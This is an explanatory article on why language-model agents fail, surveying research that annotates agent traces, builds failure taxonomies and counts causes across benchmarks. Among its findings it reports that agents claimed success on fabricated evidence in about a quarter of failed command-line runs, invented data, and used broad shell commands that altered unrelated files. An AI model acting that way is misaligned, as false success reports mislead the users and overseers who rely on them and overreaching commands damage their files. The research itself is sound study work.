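# Why language-model agents fail: what studies of annotated agent traces show

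## What counts as the cause of an agent's failure?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, works on a task over many steps. At each step the model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a command, open a web page, edit a file or query a database, and reads the result before choosing what to do next. The model only produces text. Software called the scaffold gives the model its tools, runs its calls and controls how much of the earlier exchange it still sees. Some developers call this software the harness, which OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* defines as "the full contract around the model".

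*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company. One agent plays the chief executive, and others play the programmer, reviewer and tester. They settle the design, code and tests in conversation.

Every run leaves a trace (many papers say trajectory), the step-by-step record of messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The outcome can show that a run failed, but someone has to read the trace to find out why. Traces are long, and the ones that Cemri and colleagues read by hand averaged more than 15,000 lines. Since 2025, several research groups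 have read traces, by hand or with a language model's help, and published the share of failures they attributed to each cause. The meaning of these shares depends on what each group counted as a cause.

### The suspected causes

Explanations of why agents fail mostly cite five kinds of cause. One is *environment failure*, which originates outside the agent and its instructions, as when a service does not answer, a website blocks automated visitors, or an interface has changed. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) sorts 170 failed runs by cause. It uses the label "system failure" only when the trace contains an explicit signal, such as a timeout or a refused connection, and the agent's own malformed request did not produce the error. It puts login pages, paywalls and CAPTCHAs in a separate category.

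An *underspecified instruction* leaves out something the agent needs, such as a date or an account number. To apply this label under Barke and colleagues' checklist, an annotator must name the missing item and confirm that it appears nowhere in what the agent had seen. The annotator must also confirm that the agent went ahead without the item or did not ask for it, which shifts part of the blame from the user to the agent.

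*Misread intent* means that the agent acts on a wrong interpretation of what the user wants, whether or not the request was clear. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of real sessions between developers and coding agents, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted page-by-page navigation. They classify misread intent as a symptom and list underspecified instructions among its possible causes, while Barke and colleagues classify misread intent as a root cause.

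*Context loss* occurs when the agent fails to carry forward information or a constraint from earlier in the run. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, agents reverted to a visual style that the developer had replaced, or deleted a file the developer had asked them to keep. Cemri and colleagues use a narrower definition, an unexpected truncation of the conversation history, which suggests a fault in the scaffold more than in the model.

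A *coordination breakdown* is a failure in how agents share information, divide work or take account of one another's input. In one of Cemri and colleagues' traces, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but did not pass it on to its supervisor agent. The supervisor did not request it, and the logins failed repeatedly.

A sixth possible cause is that the agent had what it needed and misused it. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that work through a command line, calls an error epistemic when the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted available information that would have prevented it. In one run, the agent had to create a shared folder. It saw the message "sudo: not found", which means only that the program sudo is missing, but concluded that it lacked permission and built the folder in the wrong place. The trace contained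 evidence against that conclusion, because the agent had set the sudo command to run only if the folder was successfully created, so the error from sudo showed that the creation had succeeded. The study separates epistemic errors from errors of competence, in which the agent lacks the knowledge or skill for the task.

Studies classify the same failure under different causes. When an agent forgets a requirement halfway through a run, Tang and colleagues call it context loss, while Zhao and colleagues call it an epistemic error. Guessing instead of asking for clarification comes under underspecified instructions in one scheme and under misalignment between agents in that of Cemri and colleagues. If a study attributes only a small share of failures to a cause, that cause may therefore be rare, or the study may have put such cases under another label.

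### How researchers build a failure taxonomy

A failure taxonomy is a fixed set of defined categories into which researchers sort failures. Many teams build theirs using grounded theory, a social science method in which readers start without categories and develop them from the material.

In the study by Barke and colleagues, three annotators read failed runs from three settings: simulated customer service for a shop, the diagnosis of incidents in cloud services, and open-ended tasks on the web and in files. Wherever the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, they noted the step, a short description that stayed close to the trace (an open code) and a reason. After marking all the failures in a run, they chose the critical one. They compared each new code with the existing ones, reused old codes where they could, and merged related codes into broader categories until further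 traces added nothing new. They ended up with nine categories. They then froze the definitions and used them to label 45 runs from other datasets, to check whether the categories fitted runs that had not shaped them. Labelling all 170 runs took 62.5 hours.

A team needs more traces to find finer categories of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a resampling test on 3,211 failed runs labeled with a three-level taxonomy. Fifty randomly drawn traces were enough to cover all 6 broad and 11 intermediate categories, but only about 81% of the 26 finest labels. Five hundred traces covered 95% of the finest labels, and the rarest appeared only in the full set. The test measures how many traces it takes to find labels that already exist, so it cannot show that another team would create the same labels from scratch.

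Categories from one system may also fit another badly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends taking open-ended notes on one's own traces before grouping them, and reports that its author's early taxonomy missed failure modes that dominated the project's traces.

The next step is to check whether people working separately assign the same labels. In each of three rounds, Cemri and colleagues had three experts label five traces, discuss every disagreement, and then rewrite, add, merge or drop categories. Agreement measured at the end of such a process is agreement among trained annotators using refined definitions. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), agreement was far lower before this kind of calibration.

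The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labelled at random, using each label as often as he or she actually did. Suppose two annotators sort 100 failed runs into "agent error" and "environment failure". Both choose agent error for 85 runs and both choose environment failure for 5. They split on the other 10, and in 5 of these each annotator is the one who blames the environment. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each annotator used "agent error" 90 times and "environment failure" 10 times, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and

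κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

If the two labels had been equally common, with both annotators choosing each label in 45 cases and still disagreeing on 10, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula covers only two annotators, so Barke and colleagues, who had three, computed kappa for each pair and took the mean.

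Tang and colleagues report plain percentages instead of kappa, arguing that very unequal categories lower kappa even when annotators mostly agree. The arithmetic above supports this, but the low kappa is still informative. In the example, at least one annotator suspected the environment in 15 runs, and both did in only 5. For estimating the share of environment failures, that overlap should be more useful than the 90% agreement.

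Reading traces by hand is slow, so the larger studies use an LLM judge, a language model that labels traces in place of a human annotator. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the trace, the definitions and some labelled examples, compared its labels with those of the experts, and then used it to label all 1,642 traces. The judge in *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work in teams, must name a primary symptom and any secondary ones, with a short piece of evidence. In *ReCast* (2026), three models each named the step at which a run went wrong, and the 384 of 1,496 failed runs without a settled vote were reviewed manually. Zhao and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 only to draft the labels, and two people then read the complete trace and decided each one.

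The evidence available to the judge also matters. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) covers agents that carry out research tasks and write up the results. Its judge examines the code and logs as well as the report, because an agent may claim a result that its code does not produce.

### One failed run and three possible labels

A run that Zhao and colleagues describe in detail shows how much judgement is still needed to identify the cause of a failure. GPT-5, in a scaffold called Terminus2, had to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records, and commit the result. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked, but it was still in its starting folder, outside any repository. At step 6, it tried to create a git branch, again saw no output, and began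 to build the site in the wrong folder. It wrote pages for the next sixteen steps without an error. At step 23, it tried to stage the files for the commit, and the command failed because the folder was not a git repository.

Zhao and colleagues mark three moments in such a run: the decisive error (here, step 2), the point after which the agent no longer recovers (step 6), and the first visible sign of trouble (step 23). The agent had four steps to correct the error, and the failure then stayed hidden for another 17. "No longer recovers" describes what happened in this run. The agent might still have saved the run at step 23 by moving the finished pages into the repository, but it did not.

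Three careful annotators could read this trace and record three different causes. One might call it an environment failure, because the terminal twice returned nothing when something was wrong. This reading has some support, since git ordinarily prints an error immediately when asked about branches outside a repository, and Zhao and colleagues do not explain why the terminal returned nothing at step 6. Another annotator might call it a false assumption, because a single command would have shown the agent which folder it was in. The command at step 2 supports this reading, because as printed it stays in the current folder and reports nothing if it finds no repository. A third annotator, working back from the first error message, might record a git error.

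All of them have read the trace correctly. The environment label refers to the *trigger condition*, a circumstance outside the agent that made an error more likely. The false assumption is the *decisive error*, the one from which the agent never recovered, and git's message is the *symptom*, the visible form of the failure. Annotators who agree to label only the decisive error must still choose among three entries in Zhao and colleagues' codebook that fit step 2: acting on an unverified assumption, misinterpreting command output, and acting before basic verification. All three belong to the epistemic group, so a disagreement over which one applies would not change that group's share, but a disagreement over the environment label would.

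*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's mistake as decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest is the decisive error. In the git run, a correct action at step 2 would probably have saved the task, and so would a check at step 6, so the definition selects step 2. The definition considers only agents' actions, so an environment failure, such as a malfunctioning tool, can never be the decisive error.

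Barke and colleagues choose the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, and allow that failure to be the system's. The two rules can place the failure at different steps of the same run. In one trace that both teams annotated, a web-browsing agent could not access a document at step 3, and Zhang and colleagues' dataset marks that step as the failure. Barke and colleagues objected that the system recovered by switching to another agent, and placed the failure at step 33, where that agent tried to open a file at a path it had made up. Both answers are defensible. If the browsing agent had fetched the document at step 3, the later mistake might never have arisen.

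The test of correcting an action is also hard to carry out. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) points out that annotators cannot be sure which action would have been correct, that they cannot regenerate the rest of the run, and that several errors may jointly produce a failure. *DoVer* (2025) notes that an agent may make several separate attempts in one session, each with its own error. Some researchers therefore rerun the agent. In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections for a step, the system re-executes everything after that step, and the step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. But agents behave differently from run to run, so a second try may succeed without any correction. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cites evidence that many apparent repairs work by chance, so corrected runs need to be compared with uncorrected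 reruns.

Researchers can also create trigger conditions on purpose, such as tool errors or reworded requests, to test whether the agent still succeeds. A class of such changes is called a *perturbation family*. The families in *When Failures Propagate* (2026) cover missing evidence, misleading evidence and altered agent decisions. The experimenters introduce these changes at a chosen step, then let the agent continue.

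### Three ways to count

After annotators label the failures, researchers still have to turn the labels into percentages. Suppose annotators read ten failed runs. The agent misread some tool output in all ten. A tool also timed out in four, and the annotators judge the timeout decisive in two of those.

| Counting rule | Environment failure | Misread output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause per failed run | 2 of 10 runs (20%) | 8 of 10 runs (80%) | 100% |
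| Several labels per run | 4 of 10 runs (40%) | 10 of 10 runs (100%) | 140% |
| Share of all labels | 4 of 14 labels (29%) | 10 of 14 labels (71%) | 100% |

Zhao and colleagues and Barke and colleagues assign one cause to each failed run. Tang and colleagues instead label episodes, each of which is one breakdown that a developer objected to, so a single session can contribute many. An episode can have several labels, so the shares add up to 106% for causes and about 131% for symptoms. Cemri and colleagues' judge can also mark several failure modes in one trace, but their 14 published percentages add up to almost exactly 100, which indicates that they are shares of all labels. A failure mode that accounts for 10% of the labels may therefore have occurred in many more than 10% of the runs, and readers can't calculate the share of runs without the labels for each run.

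Researchers choose which runs to annotate before they apply any of these rules. Zhao and colleagues left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, because incomplete traces can't be annotated. Most of these runs were cut short by problems with infrastructure and the software that ran the tests, and an operator would probably count many of them as environment failures. Tang and colleagues' method misses cases in which a developer fixed the agent's mistake without mentioning it in the chat.

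## What causes failures on benchmark tasks?

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and checks the results automatically, so researchers can compare the causes of failure across many systems. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 240 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment and a set of tests. The tests check only the final state of the environment, so an agent gets no credit for sensible steps along the way.

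The runs cover three proprietary models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) and four open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). Each model ran in three scaffolds (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2), for a total of 21 systems. The systems passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks. Two annotators labeled the root cause of each failed run, with a kappa of 0.83 before discussing their disagreements.

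### Unchecked assumptions on the command line

Each failed run received one cause, the one behind its decisive error.

| Group | Error type | What went wrong | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | The agent acted on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | It ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
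| | Output misreading | It misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | It carried on despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| | Premature action | It acted before doing basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | It lacked knowledge of the domain, a tool or a programming interface | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | It chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out incorrectly | 8.8% |
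| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Something external blocked the task | 8.8% |
| | Other | The cause fitted none of the types above | 0.6% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that coding agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they are incapable of the task. Available information here includes both what the agent had already been shown and what it could have looked up. In specification neglect, output misreading and ignored signals, which together make up 23.4% of failures, the information was in the agent's instructions or in the output of a command. In false premises and premature action, which make up 34.4%, the agent did not check, and the fact it needed may not have appeared in the trace, though a single command might have revealed it.

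The two situations can be hard to separate. The agent's conclusion from "sudo: not found" that it lacked permission counts as a false premise, even though the trace already contained evidence against it. The share of failures in which agents misused information they already had is therefore between 23% and 58%, depending on how many of the false premises were like that one. The two situations also call for different fixes. Repeating the requirements later in the run might help an agent that forgets them, but would do little for an agent that never checks which folder it is in.

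Across the 21 systems, the epistemic share ranges from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. One other system, GPT-5 in MiniSWE, is below half, at 49%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the epistemic group is still the largest in every system.

The scaffold seems to matter as well as the model. Epistemic errors account for 57% of Claude Sonnet 4's failed runs in OpenHands, 64% in MiniSWE and 80% in Terminus2. Each system contributes only about 56 failed runs, so a share near 50% has a sampling error of roughly 13 percentage points in either direction, and differences of five or ten points between two systems mean little. Even with this uncertainty, epistemic errors are common with every model and scaffold in the study.

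### Early errors and late warnings

Decisive errors come early. The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and half of the decisive errors had occurred by step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent no longer recovered. Among runs that showed any visible sign of failure, the median first sign came at about step 16.

There was usually little time to correct the decisive error. The median gap between that error and the point of no recovery was one step, and in 39% of the runs there was no gap. However, 239 runs (about a fifth) stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

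After the point of no recovery, only 18% of the failed runs stopped quickly. In another 24%, the agent noticed a problem but spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong thing, and these runs account for 39% of all the steps wasted after that point. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent at some stage claimed success based on fabricated evidence. Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, so it is mostly a consequence of an earlier error, though a reader who starts from the end of the trace could easily record it as the cause.

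Errors alone do not separate failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one. Visible warnings don't separate them either. An error signal, such as an error message or a failed check, appeared in 74% of the successful runs and 72% of the failed ones. The difference lies in the response. The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but in only 37% of failed runs did it do so before recovery became impossible. (The 92% must refer to runs that received a signal, because only 74% of all successful runs did.)

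Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends less on whether an error is visible than on whether the agent acts on it. The figures support this, but the comparison uses a stricter test for failed runs. A successful run has no point of no recovery, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only responses before that point count, and the median first visible sign came about four steps after the median point of no recovery. In many failed runs, the first sign may have come too late for a response to count. Timing therefore probably explains some of the gap between 92% and 37%, but the two percentages don't show how much.

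Some causes of failure are also easier to detect than others. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. When given just the task's name as context, it detected 38% of the failures caused by the environment, 15% of those caused by false premises and 3% of those caused by neglected requirements. With the task's core requirements added, the figures rose to 42%, 32% and 22%. A reader has to know a requirement to notice that the agent forgot it, whereas the trace itself shows that a service was unreachable. Counting causes by searching logs for errors will therefore probably overstate the share of failures caused by the environment rather than by the agent's own mistakes.

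### The runs that never finished

The 9.4% environment share applies only to runs that an annotator could read to the end. Zhao and colleagues expected 5,040 runs from 240 tasks and 21 systems but left out 1,197 (24%), most of which ended because of infrastructure problems.

They then kept only the 89 tasks with runs from all 21 systems, so that every system would face the same tasks. This makes the comparison fairer, but probably also favours tasks whose environments worked reliably. Failed executions made another 75 runs on those tasks unavailable, which left 1,794 runs, 610 of them successful.

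By a rough calculation, counting all 1,197 excluded abnormal runs as environment failures would raise the environment share of failures from 9% to 38% and lower the epistemic share from 58% to 39%. This assumes that the 3,843 completed runs on all 240 tasks failed at the same rate as the annotated ones (66%) and for the same reasons, which would give about 2,540 failures, roughly 240 of them due to the environment. The true environment share is probably below 38%, because the excluded runs include timeouts, and an agent can run out of time through its own bad decisions. The 9.4% figure covers only failures in runs where the infrastructure held up well enough for the agent to finish.

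### How the setting changes the shares

All of these runs were in similar environments, with complete written instructions and no user to consult. The 170 failed runs that Barke and colleagues annotated come from four sources that are more varied, and the share of failures from each cause differs a great deal between them.

The first source is τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A single agent running on GPT-4o attempted 115 of its shop tasks, such as returning an order or changing an address, and failed 39. The second source is Flash, a Microsoft system in which several agents follow a troubleshooting guide to diagnose recurring incidents in production cloud services (42 runs). The third is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and run code (44 runs). The last 45 runs come from earlier failure datasets by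 Cemri and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues.

| Cause of the critical failure | What it covers | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | Wrong conclusions from what a tool returned | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% |
| Instruction or plan adherence | Skipping required steps or adding unplanned ones | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
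| Underspecified intent | Information missing at that point in the run | 33.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invention of information | Made-up facts, or relevant facts dropped or altered | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% |
| Intent–plan misalignment | Misreading the user's goal or constraints | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocked the agent | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% |
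| System failure | A tool or service could not be reached | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Intent not supported | No tool existed for the requested action | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| Invalid invocation | A malformed tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |

The last column adds up to only 97.7%, which corresponds to 44 of the 45 runs. Each column covers so few runs that one run accounts for more than two percentage points.

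Underspecified intent is the most common cause of failure on τ-bench and does not occur on Magentic-One. Barke and colleagues use this label when the agent cannot complete the task because it lacks information at that point in the run. The difference may be due to how the tasks are designed. In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to ask during the conversation for details the customer has not volunteered. Magentic-One's tasks are research questions in the style of GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general assistants. These questions normally include all the information needed to identify one correct answer, and there is no customer to question.

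The 33.3% represents 13 runs in which GPT-4o dealt with a simulated customer. It does not measure how often real customers leave things out, and a simulated customer may withhold details that a person would mention unprompted. We also can't infer anything about vague requests in general from the 0%, because the benchmark's designers had removed such requests in advance. Flash has no customer either, yet 19% of its failures carry the label, so the incident report or the troubleshooting guide presumably left something out.

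System failures follow a similar pattern. Six of the 42 Flash runs failed this way, against two of the 128 runs from the other three sources. Flash queries live cloud infrastructure when someone has reported an incident, so some of the services it needs may not be working properly. In one run, a query to Kusto, a Microsoft database service, failed because of a fault at the endpoint that receives queries. The shop in τ-bench consists of a few databases built for the benchmark, so connections have far fewer chances to fail.

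Nine of the 44 Magentic-One runs failed because of an access restriction or a safety policy, as one might expect of agents that browse the open web. External obstacles, meaning these cases and the system failures together, were decisive in 23% of the Magentic-One runs and 14% of the Flash runs, but only 3% of the τ-bench runs. In this sample, environment failures made up a larger share when agents depended more on live systems run by other people.

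However, when a page is blocked late in a run, an earlier mistake may have caused the failure. In one Magentic-One run, a safety filter stopped the agents at step 51, but the directing agent had earlier wrongly assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and based its plan on that. Barke and colleagues' annotators labelled the run as invention of information. Annotators most often have to choose between several possible causes with Magentic-One, where they marked 295 separate failures in 44 runs, almost seven per run. They marked about 1.3 per run on τ-bench and Flash, which leaves much less room for disagreement over which failure was critical.

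Misinterpreted tool output is the most common cause overall, accounting for about 52 of the 170 runs. Zhao and colleagues report only 4.4% for output misreading, probably because Barke and colleagues define their category more broadly, to include wrong assumptions that result from a tool's output. That category would probably include the "sudo: not found" run, which Zhao and colleagues classified as a false premise. In both studies, agents often had, or could easily have obtained, evidence that would have prevented the error.

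### What happens when the tools change

Annotation can identify the agent's mistake, but it can't show whether a different environment would have prevented it. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this by labelling failures, changing the tools in response, and rerunning the agents.

The study used five workloads: airline customer service, shop customer service, work with files, customer records in a business database, and medical records. It drew 50 tasks from each, analysed the failures on 30, and set aside the other 20 to test whether its changes also helped on tasks it had not analysed. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and produced 142 failed runs.

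The researchers broke each task into subtasks to locate the failure. To move tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option, for example, an agent must look up the customer, retrieve the reservations, find the cheapest alternative and change the booking. The researchers labelled the first subtask that the agent got wrong, ignoring mistakes that it corrected without harm. They also treated decisions and actions as separate subtasks, so wrongly judging that a ticket can be changed is a different failure from judging correctly and then entering the wrong flight.

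Song and colleagues distinguish three main kinds of failure. In an *exploration failure*, the agent does not gather all the information it needs, or loses track of where it is, such as which folder it is in. In an *exploitation failure*, the agent has the information but uses it incorrectly. In *resource exhaustion*, the agent reaches the limit of 20 turns or 20,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before finishing. Exploration failures made up 30%, 27% and 29% of the total for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3.

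The counts for GPT-4.1 on the 150 analysed tasks show the other kinds too, before and after the changes to the tools.

| First failure in the run | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration: did not find the necessary information | 13 | 2 |
| Exploration: lost track of its current position | 3 | 1 |
| Exploitation: processed a tool's output incorrectly | 14 | 6 |
| Exploitation: broke or misapplied a rule of the domain | 4 | 4 |
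| Exploitation: did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Resource exhaustion | 12 | 8 |
| Total failed runs | 53 | 32 |

Before the changes, exploitation failures accounted for 25 of the 53 failed runs, or 47%. Some percentages in Song and colleagues' text are higher than the counts in their table imply. For example, they attribute 88% of the shop failures to exploitation and 45% to resource exhaustion, which cannot both be right if each run has one label. Their table lists 6 exploitation failures and 5 resource-exhaustion failures among 11 shop runs. Its overall share of exploration failures matches the 30% in the text, so the counts are safer to use.

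Agents often misused information they had already retrieved, making mistakes in simple operations on it. One agent collected all the right handling times for customer cases but miscalculated their average. In a small additional test, Song and colleagues gave the model the same operation with only the relevant data, and report that it then succeeded consistently. They conclude that the model could do the calculation but was distracted by the other material in its context, such as system instructions, earlier messages and irrelevant tool output.

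This test reveals more than reading a trace, because an annotator who sees only a wrong average has to guess whether the model was unable to calculate it. It supports Zhao and colleagues' distinction between epistemic errors and errors of competence. However, Song and colleagues do not give a success rate for the repeated operations, and the test does not examine their explanation, which is a hypothesis about how language models distribute attention over a long text.

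The changes to the tools were of several kinds:

- Tools that search or navigate now reported more of their surroundings. The command for changing folders, for example, confirmed the new folder and listed its contents.
- Tools did common calculations in advance, so that a product search also returned the products sorted by price.
- Tools checked the domain's rules. The airline's booking tool rejected forbidden changes, and its reservation lookup stated which bookings the agent could modify.
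- When one tool call usually followed another, the environment ran both and returned the results together, which saved turns and tokens.

The changes raised the three models' success rates by an average of 11.8 percentage points on the analysed tasks and 7.0 points on tasks the researchers set aside. The 7.0-point gain is the better estimate of what a developer could expect, because the researchers designed the changes around failures in the analysed tasks. The average gain ranged from 6.7 to 12.5 points depending on the workload.

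The clearest case is the medical tasks, where the tool for retrieving a patient's records returned only some of them by default. Agents often did not realize that the list was incomplete, and this accounted for at least 90% of the medical failures with each model. When Song and colleagues added the number of existing records and the number returned to the tool's output, the ten GPT-4.1 failures of this kind disappeared. Four runs then failed by exceeding the token limit, because the agents were reading much more data.

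It can be unclear whether a silently shortened list is an environment failure or an agent's mistake. Under the definitions of Barke and colleagues, it would not be a system failure, because the tool was reachable and worked as designed. Zhao and colleagues' annotators might well have called it a false premise. Yet the researchers removed the failures without changing the agent. A count of decisive errors can therefore attribute a small share to the environment even when a better environment would prevent many of the errors.

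When a revised tool lists the bookings the agent may change, it does part of the agent's work, so the resulting improvement doesn't show that the original tool was at fault. The changes reduced exploration failures from 16 to 3, but exploitation failures only from 25 to 21, because failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11. Song and colleagues attribute this rise to agents getting past earlier failures that had masked later ones. They made no changes aimed at instruction following because they regarded the user's request as fixed.

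### Harder tasks and newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail for other reasons. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence with Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of 1,490 professional tasks in 55 fields, including finance, engineering and medicine. Experts contributed projects that they had already completed, and the agent has to deliver a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a report or a 3D model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, earned full marks on 13.2% of the public tasks. Sun and colleagues sorted its failures by root cause:

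| Group | Cause | Share of classified failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| | Stopped early or left deliverables unfinished | 17% |
| Understanding (31%) | Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| | Invented data or results | 6% |
| Execution (22%) | Wrong output format | 10% |
| | Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| | Failed interaction with a graphical interface | 4% |

Language models did all of this labelling. OpenAI's Codex read the logs of each failed run and wrote an analysis, which GPT-4o used to assign a category. To limit the cost, Sun and colleagues told Codex to rely on a shorter log of the agent's interactions instead of reading the full transcript. They do not describe any human check of the labels.

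They conclude that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck, but their own breakdown only partly supports this. Gaps in domain knowledge account for 25% of the failures, while wrong strategy accounts for 30%. They reserved "wrong strategy" for cases in which the agent violated an explicit constraint of the task or chose a fundamentally wrong method for reasons other than ignorance of the field. They also told GPT-4o to choose the knowledge category whenever a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, which favours that category because an expert would avoid many kinds of mistake. Even so, nearly half of the failures ended up in the approach group. The 25% for domain knowledge is close to the 24% that Zhao and colleagues report for knowledge gaps in command-line tasks, but the tasks and methods differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

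The table has no environment group because of how Sun and colleagues counted failures. Their labelling scheme includes an infrastructure category for timeouts and for graphical interfaces that fail because of a problem with the tool. In the published shares, they leave out the timeouts and list the interface failures under execution. Runs that reached the five-hour limit made up 4.5% of all Claude Code runs on the benchmark. The environment's share would still be small if these runs were added back, but a timeout can also result from an agent's slow progress.

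Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDBENCH*, looked at everyday office tasks in seven languages, such as updating a spreadsheet and notifying a colleague by email. They inspected 400 failed runs by hand, from nine models that ranged from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 to much smaller ones, and sorted them into six patterns:

| Pattern | What the agent did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor capture | Edited a file whose name resembled the right one | 24.6% |
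| Redundant inspection | Read the same material repeatedly without acting | 19.1% |
| Shell over-reach | Used a broad system command that affected other files | 17.8% |
| Locale mismatch | Wrote dates or numbers in the wrong country's format | 15.2% |
| Premature termination | Stopped after meeting only part of the requirements | 13.7% |
| Schema violation | Produced an action that the system could not read | 9.6% |

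These patterns describe behaviour more than causes. An agent that edits last year's budget instead of this year's may have misread the request, skipped a check or lost track of the file name. The benchmark's design also affects each pattern's share of failures, because Ranaldi and colleagues placed 15 to 20 misleading files in each workspace and counted any change to an unrelated file as a failure. Fewer such files would presumably lead to less distractor capture. None of the six patterns involves a fault in the environment, but such faults had little chance to occur because the agents worked in a closed test environment without live websites.

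Locale mismatch is the type of failure closest to misuse of available information. According to Ranaldi and colleagues, agents in these cases understood the instruction but applied the conventions of the wrong country. In an Italian task, the agent found the correct outstanding balance but failed the check because it did not write the balance in the Italian format. Locale mismatch accounts for 6.8% of the failures in English and 21.4% of those in the other languages.

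In their study, reaching the step limit was usually a symptom of an earlier problem. When they reran the tasks with six of the models and raised the maximum from 30 steps to 50, the share of tasks completed without damage to other files rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, because the agents spent most of the extra steps on further inspection and unproductive edits. In Song and colleagues' business database, by contrast, a single query could return more than 200 cases and use up much of the token budget. Three of the five GPT-4.1 runs that had failed there for lack of resources succeeded once the tool returned the average along with the cases.

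## Do multi-agent systems fail mostly through poor coordination?

Magentic-One and Flash are multi-agent systems, but Barke and colleagues' nine categories include no label for a coordination breakdown. If one agent kept a fact from another, the annotators had to record the failure as something else. Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by contrast, has a group of labels called "inter-agent misalignment".

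The 1,642 traces come from seven systems, but three of them supply 83% of the total. ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both simulate software companies, account for 760 traces. AG2's MathChat, in which a student agent and an assistant agent solve mathematics problems together, accounts for another 597. Magentic-One contributed 195, and HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus contributed 30 each. The percentages below therefore mostly describe agents that write small programs, such as a chess game, or do mathematics.

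| Group | Failure mode | What it covers | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues (44.2%) | Step repetition | Repeating steps that were already complete | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Not recognising when the work should end | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | Breaking a stated requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Losing recent exchanges and returning to an earlier state | 2.8% |
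| | Disobeying the role specification | Acting outside an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Reasoning–action mismatch | Acting differently from one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Task derailment | Drifting away from the objective | 7.4% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | Going ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Conversation reset | Restarting a dialogue for no good reason | 2.2% |
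| | Ignoring another agent's input | Disregarding what another agent contributed | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | Not sharing something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | Checking the work, but badly | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Skipping some or all of the checks | 8.2% |
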